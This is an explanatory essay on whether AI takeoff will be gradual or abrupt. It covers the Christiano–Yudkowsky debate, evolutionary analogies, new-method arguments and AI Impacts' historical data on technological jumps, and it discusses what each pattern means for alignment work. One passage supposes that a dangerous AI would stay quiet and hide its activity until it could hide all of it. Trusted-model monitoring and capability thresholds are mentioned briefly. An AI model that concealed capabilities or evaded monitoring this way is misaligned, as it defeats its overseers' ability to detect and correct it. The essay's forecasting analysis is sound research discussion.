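# Will Future AI Progress Resemble Past Progress? The Evidence, and What It Means for the Timing of Alignment Work

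## The question, the terms and three consequences for alignment

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it would be gradual or abrupt, mostly because they disagree about how well past AI progress predicts future progress. If it is a good guide, extending the trends of the last decade gives a fair idea of what AI will be able to do in two or five years. If it is a poor guide, something about advanced AI, usually thought to be its ability to do AI research, will change or break those trends. The answer affects how much alignment work, meaning the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intended, people have to finish in advance, and how much they can do as they go, by watching real systems fail and fixing them.

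### Speed and continuity

People usually describe the two camps as expecting a "fast" or a "slow" takeoff, but those words mix the question of how long takeoff lasts with the question of whether AI gets there in small steps or makes a big leap along the way.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined slow, moderate and fast takeoffs only by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, presents Bostrom's definition alongside a later one.

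The later definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" measures takeoff by its effect on the economy. Takeoff is slow, in Christiano's sense, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose output grew by 3% a year through 2039 and then doubled during 2040. Output would also double over the four years from 2037 to 2040, but that interval wouldn't count because it includes 2040.

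This kind of slow takeoff is still very quick. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate. That is growth of a little under 3% a year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. The definition only requires that the four-year doubling come first, so output could double again in the fifth year, leaving an economy four times the size it was five years before. By Bostrom's timescales, a takeoff like that would probably count as moderate.

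A fast takeoff, defined the same way, is one in which the great jump in AI capability comes before weaker AI has transformed the economy. In Christiano's words, growth would go "from 3%/year to 3000%/year without stopping at 30%/year". The two sides therefore differ mainly about the time before superintelligence, and Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the fast view, objected in their 2021 exchange that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts to come later, counted from today. Others dislike the word "slow" itself. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because newcomers hear "slow" and think that advanced AI is a long way off.

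A more serious problem with measuring takeoff by output is that AI could improve enormously inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Yudkowsky expects roughly this, with the economy growing about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate how fast capabilities improve from how fast they spread through the economy. This seems right, because either speed can change without the other.

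Continuous progress means progress without large jumps above the earlier trend, though it can still be very quick. A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can), the research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by extending the past trend and calculating how many years of progress the step is worth. Computer chess made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years, and anything above about ten years counts as large. The group leaves out cases where a measure starts from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first scooter would be worth infinitely many years of progress even though it is unimportant.

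How to extend a trend is partly a matter of judgment, as the group admits, and so is what to measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Progress is equally fast in both years and would look smooth on a graph of IQ, but someone watching only the effects would see nothing and then an upheaval.

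### Four patterns

The curve of AI capability could take four broad shapes from here. Suppose AI has been gaining ten points a year on an index that combines many tests.

- The old trend continues: the index gains ten points next year, and ten the year after.
- The trend steepens smoothly: the yearly gains go 12, 15, 20, 30, and no single system lands far above the one before it.
- The trend jumps: one new system gains a hundred points at once, which is ten years of progress at the old rate.
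- The trend flattens: the gains shrink to seven points, then four, then two.

Even under the first of these patterns, in which the past trend continues, change can be fast. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, doubled about every seven months. Five more years of a trend like that would multiply the length by about 380, from an hour of work to more than two months. The patterns can also follow one another. A jump might lead to a long plateau or to a steeper climb. If the trend steepened smoothly, the first few months would be hard to tell from ordinary noise around the old trend.

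Christiano's view fits the second pattern and Yudkowsky's the third. Sarma and colleagues describe another camp, which expects persistent bottlenecks in hardware, data or new ideas. Its members think these bottlenecks might put a decade or more between AI that can do all of AI research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. That would look like the first pattern or the fourth.

Governments have begun to plan around similar lists. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes slowed, continued and taken-off trajectories. Neither list separates a sudden jump from a smooth climb to the same level, since both sort futures mainly by how capable AI has become by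 2030. That may be adequate for labour market planning, but it is less helpful for alignment, where a good deal depends on which systems existed before AI reached that level.

Hobbs and colleagues put no probabilities on their scenarios and concluded that the evidence as of October 2025 could not rule out any of them, including a plateau. The Government Office for Science, which had about eight more months of evidence, expected capabilities to keep rising to 2030, but it also declined to say how likely each scenario was.

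### Why the trend might steepen

The main reason to expect steepening is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. For example, researchers in a laboratory would use their current model to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train. The next model would arrive sooner, or be better, than it would have without that help. The researchers would then use that model to help build its successor, and because it is better at research than the last one, it would save them more time.

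Parts of this already happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives what he calls minor examples: AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover both cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch.

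The loop might explode, with each round bringing a larger or quicker gain than the last. It might instead speed progress up by a fixed multiple, in which case the curve would steepen for a while and then settle at a new rate. Or it might fizzle out, and the old trend could then carry on much as before or flatten for other reasons. Much depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Even an explosion would have to stop somewhere, and Ord expects some limit to interrupt it well before the infinite growth in some of the mathematical models.

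A feedback loop alone does not create a discontinuity. AI Impacts points out that each step would be only a little faster than the one before, although if growth sped up enough, and soon enough, people living through it might not be able to tell it from a jump. A true jump also requires a threshold, a level of ability below which self-improvement achieves almost nothing and just above which it works well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls threshold effects the most compelling argument for a jump, but says crossing them will probably make little difference.

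### A short history of the debate

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this idea in a long series of blog posts, which fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* ("foom" means AI improving itself very quickly). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, and thought that uploaded human brains would come first. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky went back to Good's argument and tried to work out how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Christiano's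 2018 essay revived the case for gradual progress with new arguments that did not involve uploaded brains. In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage, and the two then argued directly. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so their positions were closer than the labels suggest.

### Three questions for alignment

People might not recognise dangerous capability as it approaches. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. The promise offers little protection if a model passes the threshold before anyone has thought to test for it. Governments might also miss a danger that a company's own staff see clearly, if AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them.

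Whether there would be time to respond to misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its developers intended, depends on how much people can get done in the months available, not just on the number of months. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and react. If AI sped up safety research by as much as capabilities, a short takeoff would be less alarming.

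The failures of weaker systems can teach us about stronger ones only if the two are similar enough. Much alignment research depends on this similarity, because it consists of finding faults in present models and training them away. So does the hope of a warning shot, a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger before it is fatal. Methods in which a trusted model checks the work of a more capable one also depend on it, and they get harder as the gap between the two grows. Continuity matters more than speed here, because a fast takeoff made of small steps still produces intermediate systems, even if nobody has long to study them.

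Each pattern would have different implications:

| If the trend... | Recognition | Response | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues | People can extend the old line and get a rough date for each level of ability. | The time available is about what past progress would suggest. | Each system is a familiar step beyond the last, so lessons have a fair chance of carrying over. |
| steepens smoothly | Signs appear in advance, but dates from the old line come out too late. | Each step leaves less time than the one before. | Intermediate systems exist, but researchers have less and less time with each. |
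| jumps | The trend gives little or no warning. | People have to rely mostly on what they prepared beforehand. | The systems that might have taught the lesson never exist. |
| flattens | Forecasts from the old line raise false alarms. | There is more time, and most of the trouble comes from systems already in use. | Lessons from present systems stay relevant, because the next ones are much like them. |

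These differences affect what people ought to be working on now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should worry about being able to steer governments and companies. In a fast takeoff, the theory has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, though a single careful developer might then be able to apply it without persuading anyone else. A slow takeoff leaves room for trial and error, but it also involves many companies and governments with their own interests, and none of them would control the result.

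## Arguments from first principles and from human evolution

Until a few years ago, there was no AI near human level to measure, so people argued about takeoff from general claims about how technology develops and from human evolution, the one case in which a highly intelligent species has appeared. These arguments still matter, partly because some concern kinds of AI that nobody has built yet.

### A slightly worse version first

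Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for gradual progress from roughly these premises:

1. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself.
2. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make it first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

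If all of this holds, the world will have very powerful AI for some time before it has overwhelmingly powerful AI. Christiano also made this point in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by raising half as much, training an AI that could merely transform the economy, and collecting enormous profits for those six months.

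In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of their exchange, Christiano applied this to programming. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and so on until they greatly sped up programming, all well before anything drastic happened. He reasoned the same way about self-improvement. If an AI could become superintelligent in a day, then an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first.

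The argument depends heavily on how many people are working on a problem. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that suddenly played Go far better than earlier software. When the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined the discussion a few days later, all three returned to this case, and Christiano attributed the rapid progress to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. He had already said that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that this one amounted to only a few years of progress.

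This seems a fair reply, and it makes the claim more precise, since jumps should then be common where investment is low and rare where it is high. We can also see from it when Christiano's argument would fail. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

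### The missing piece

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the inference from "slightly worse" to "almost as valuable". An early system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas a later one needs and still not have close to 95% of the later system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. Some abilities work only once the last piece is in place. If general intelligence is one of them, AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelming through a change that looks small to the engineers who make it.

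Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Similarly, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also used the example of a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If a pile starts with a thousand neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones, fewer than one is left on average after 10,000 generations, compared with about 22 million if each produces 1.001.

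I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion also involves growth that sustains itself past a threshold, but the nuclear pile gives Yudkowsky's argument only limited support. Just above the threshold, the number of neutrons grows by only 0.1% per generation and takes about 700 generations to double. Piles can run away quickly because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI takes months to train, people might hardly notice at first that AI had crossed the threshold.

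The other examples come from small fields with few competitors, where Christiano would expect jumps too. Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often happen in a neglected part of a big field. The world was spending plenty on vehicles when the Wright brothers built their plane, but not on that kind of vehicle. So even a trillion dollars of AI research might not prevent a jump if the decisive prototype is an unusual one that hardly anyone else is funding. Christiano replied that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too.

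Yudkowsky thought economic output might stay on trend until AI ended the world, partly because regulation would prevent AI from raising it sooner. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is trials and approvals, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. The technology that ends the world might also have made a true self-driving car possible, but governments would have taken a few years too long to approve it. A dangerous AI would also have reasons to stay quiet, since a system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do better to wait.

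Christiano doubted that every government would block everything, and listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as areas where AI could raise output. Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, that's not a reason to expect AI's abilities to jump, because slow approvals could hide smooth improvement.

Smooth curves are also easy to draw afterwards. Yudkowsky said that whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a different problem with curves drawn in advance. Researchers can often predict a model's "perplexity" (a measure of how badly it predicts text) a year or two ahead. But nobody could have said beforehand which level of perplexity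 would correspond to which level of skill at chess, and nobody knows which level would be dangerous.

AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, by contrast, argues that no capability threshold is particularly significant, and that comparing AI to nuclear weapons reliably leads to bad predictions.

The missing-piece argument is hard to test, because smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a later jump. When Christiano kept asking for predictions, Yudkowsky answered that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. They found little to bet on, though they later made a bet about a mathematics olympiad medal. Yudkowsky did agree that if AI clearly caused world output to grow 10% in a year, that would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

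### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the best evidence that a missing piece of this kind can exist. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their brains are built from much the same parts. Yet only humans have mathematics and spaceships. If a small biological change caused that difference, a small change to an AI might have a similar effect.

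In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase had dramatic results. That second step took seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls this comparison very forced, and it is, since nothing suggests that evolution and AI research keep the same proportions.

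Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology or culture could go unused for a long time. Once those abilities began to help them survive and reproduce, evolution improved them quickly. AI developers are trying to build useful systems all along, so easy improvements shouldn't go unused in the same way. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, its sales soar, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

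Yudkowsky granted that AI might follow a different path, because developers are aiming at generality. But he thought the human case was still evidence of what is possible. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and they turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. So there must be some fairly small change that brings a whole range of abilities at once, regardless of why evolution found it late.

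The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Ngo gave only 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and considered three explanations for why they have so little of it:

- Culture isn't very useful until an animal's other mental and social skills are good enough (40% likely to be the main explanation).
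- Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly, partly because language takes both a speaker and a listener (45%).
- Culture requires skills too complex for animals to acquire without better general abilities (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's reply well. The first would mean that usefulness itself can rise abruptly. If each person in a chain copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about ten steps on average. At 95% it survives about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture the whole time.

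Ngo was even more doubtful that humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to AI, giving this a 30% chance. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Modern developers also don't design most of an AI's internal details. They set up a training process that finds them. If developers can't easily measure the abilities they want, they may train on something measurable and hope those abilities develop too, which is close to how evolution worked. The 2020 language model GPT-3 learned to predict text and picked up many other skills along the way.

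When people overlook a good idea and find it later, growth in computing power in the meantime could make the resulting jump in progress bigger. This would happen if ideas and computing power make each other more valuable. If they instead substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power would smooth out the uneven arrival of ideas. Ngo leaned towards the first possibility, but with a lot of uncertainty.

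*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that there must have been simple changes, because humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. It argues that the important question is whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent changes. That seems right, and it makes much of the discussion of chimpanzees irrelevant. Ngo also noted a difference between animals and AI that favours Christiano's view. An animal has to do everything for itself, whereas people can do what an AI can't, so an incomplete AI can still be useful.

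Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the analogy fails for a different reason. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans avoided much of that loss through culture. AI developers never faced it on the same scale, because they can keep data, code and trained models, so they can't make an equally large gain by reducing it. Culture explains a good deal of the human leap without any special feature of the brain, though it doesn't rule one out.

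### A new method

The arguments so far are mostly about whether AI jumps along its current path. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects the jump to come from somewhere else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues as follows:

1. The human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, and the whole design of the brain fits into a small genome, so the core of intelligence must be fairly simple.
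2. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack that core. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go.
3. An AI that learned more as a brain does would have to work its way up to human understanding from scratch, and would look useless next to LLMs until it was nearly finished.

Byrnes therefore expects that getting from the first impressive results of such a method to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, and between zero and two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario built around LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. His case for a sharp takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, although that could shorten the takeoff further. He expects the method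 to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

The longest comment under the essay repeats Christiano's argument. The commenter expects a weaker version of the new method to come first, probably on an enormous cluster of computers, and to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the method with LLMs, which would smooth the transition. Even a method with a simple core can take a long time to develop. Thirty pages might be enough to explain how LLMs work, but getting them to their present level took many years. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo that Byrnes uses as a model, would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

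Another objection is that natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably contains many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, and researchers might need a long time to find them all. But engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which its inventors built it. One commenter notes that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece goes in.

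Byrnes accepts that early versions will exist, but expects few people to notice them because they will do nothing that LLMs can't already do. This is a clever answer to Christiano. With better LLMs, a new method would go unnoticed for longer, but the jump would also be smaller because the method would be overtaking a more capable AI. It's also hard to see why imitation couldn't help at all. Byrnes says that a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it, but developers could presumably use human data in other ways.

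Byrnes argued that such a powerful method could exist without anyone having found it yet, because simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases could have had wheels many years earlier, and researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework. Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines. But AI has already found better algorithms for training neural networks, as Ord noted, so it might well find the new method itself. Byrnes anticipated this possibility but said he was more worried about what would happen after the method was found.

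Alexander takes a more relaxed view of new methods in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which mainly argues against assuming that they would take decades to arrive. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, is nine years old. The rule of thumb that things last about as long again as they already have gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander thinks progress would then most likely continue from wherever LLMs had stopped, at the same rate, because laboratories could quickly give the new method all the computing power it needed. But if Ngo is right that ideas are worth more when computing power is plentiful, that same computing power could allow a new idea to cause a jump in progress.

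### What large language models have settled

As Christiano predicted, LLMs have been useful for years without being able to do everything people can. Coding assistants, for example, were mediocre at first and then got better. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a world with trillions of dollars going into AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and companies have since moved a long way towards it. This counts against the idea that AI would attract little money until a small group suddenly built something overwhelming.

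It counts less against a later jump. Yudkowsky also said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, there was a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions but still no general intelligence. Byrnes's argument assumes that LLMs will be impressive. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he stood by his view but regretted the word "plateau". He noted that chess programs keep getting better every couple of years but still aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving while lacking something essential, though the more they can do, the harder it becomes to say what they lack.

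A takeoff in Christiano's economic sense has not begun. World output is still growing at its usual rate, which both sides expected at this stage, so this growth supports neither side. But it does make a slow takeoff harder to complete in a short time. If output grew 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Anyone who expects superintelligence to double world output within one year before then should probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if every measure of AI capability rises smoothly.

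None of these arguments establishes how fast AI will progress. Mediocre self-improvement will come before excellent self-improvement, but Yudkowsky complained that "before" could mean five years or five days. Ngo called his percentages very rough, and Byrnes introduced his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno". Analogies can't supply the missing numbers, because there is always another one available. AI can be compared to the Industrial Revolution, which was slow, or to the atomic bomb, which was sudden. The arguments do expose the assumptions behind each view. Christiano's argument assumes that the important ideas will attract plenty of competitors, and Byrnes's assumes that early versions of a new method will be nearly useless. Neither assumption follows from the nature of intelligence, and how often technologies have behaved in either way is a historical question.

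## How often other technologies departed from their trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough count of the times technologies suddenly jumped ahead of their trends. Katja Grace and colleagues spent about five years looking for such jumps.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started with about ninety suggestions gathered from friends, social media, a bounty on their website and image searches for abrupt graphs. For each one they pursued, they looked for something measurable with a long enough history. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the brightness of lamps and the number of books.

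Each jump is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been gaining 2 units a year and then gained 50 in one step, that step equals 25 years of progress. If the previous record was five years old, five years of progress was already expected, so the jump is 20 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

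The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend. If the measure in the first example stood at 100 and had been growing by 2% a year instead of 2 units a year, the step to 150 would equal about 20 years of progress. The difference can be far larger. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

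Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Many of these mean little, because the earlier data was so sparse or noisy that a point far from the line isn't surprising. The researchers therefore judged, case by case, which jumps clearly broke with an established trend. Twelve trends (32%) had a clear jump of at least a hundred years, and ten events caused all of them:

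| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
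| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress.

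### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to nearly twice as powerful, doubling roughly every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or about 11 doublings beyond the best earlier explosives. At the old rate, that increase would have taken roughly 5,000 to 6,000 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

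*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) suggests several possible reasons for the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power. The bomb used a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and it needed a critical mass of material to work. The United States also spent about $23 billion on it, in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that most physicists did not think such a bomb plausible until about 1939, and that the money may have followed because they could already see how big the jump would be. This fits poorly with Christiano's argument that heavy investment makes progress smooth, since nobody had a reason to spend a little on a slightly worse atomic bomb first.

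But the jump mostly disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear progress on that measure, though its evidence was weak. The post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also puts the early cost close to that of conventional explosives, but estimates that by 1950 atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. That progress was very fast but took several years.

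AI Impacts found no jump in progress against syphilis from penicillin, although syphilis was one of the drug's main early uses. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Treatment had already been improving rapidly. The previous drug worked about as well on patients who took it, although it was horrible to take. Not long before that, doctors were still using mercury, and some had begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

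### Where the jumps came from

Some jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. People could have seen this jump coming by tracking the speed and range of planes, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone. Grace thinks people could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused in the same way. So Yudkowsky was right that the last piece can make an enormous difference, but these jumps were predictable.

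Jumps were also much more common in features that weren't the main point of a product. The 16 trends of this kind, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in the measures they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. This supports Christiano's view, though Grace lists how effort affects the smoothness of progress as an open question.

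Only two of the 38 trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI. Neither had a ten-year jump, but two trends are too few to settle much, and later benchmarks need separate treatment.

### A base rate

The AI Impacts researchers went looking for jumps, so their 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 19 jumps were big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

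Sempere guessed that a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four technologies, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the technologies on the list and found large, clear jumps in three. That is close to Sempere's guess, but eight cases is a small sample, and one person's reading of Wikipedia gives only a rough estimate.

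Excluding printing, the technologies that had a big jump took an average of 88 years to have their first, with a range of 13 to 163 years. These waits are counted from when the technology began, or from 1750 if it was older. Sempere therefore estimated that about 10% of technologies ever have a large, clear jump, with about a 1% chance per year for those that do. For AI, Sempere raised these figures to 30% and 2%, without claiming a principled basis. Over ten years, the first pair of figures gives about a 1% chance of a large jump, and the second gives 5% to 6%.

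### Growth modes

A jump often marks the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

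Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argued that the world economy has changed speed in a similar way. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of world output into three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, and about every 909 years once they farmed. In Hanson's model, output under industry should eventually double every 6.3 years. The doubling time was still about 15 years when Hanson wrote because, according to the model, the change to industry was not yet complete.

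Each change was quick by the standards of the old economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a plainer account from 2008, Hanson says that the change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few centuries, in both cases less than one doubling time of the earlier period. Most inventions, including computers and plastics, had no such effect on the growth rate. Hanson thinks the next change would have to come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour, such as machine intelligence. If it were like the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by those numbers actually gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range fits the 6.3-year doubling time better.)

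Hanson's 54 data points on world output came mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred ancient output from population estimates, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates.

The model's dates are also unreliable. In Hanson's preferred version, industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020. If the industrial period lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next period should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also fitted the model to data up to 1900 and used it to predict the following century. The preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler version predicted 35-fold growth, but it needed an extra period with a 58-year doubling time,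 which Hanson found hard to interpret. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates. Even the rates look doubtful now, since world output doubles about every 25 years and there is no sign of the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years.

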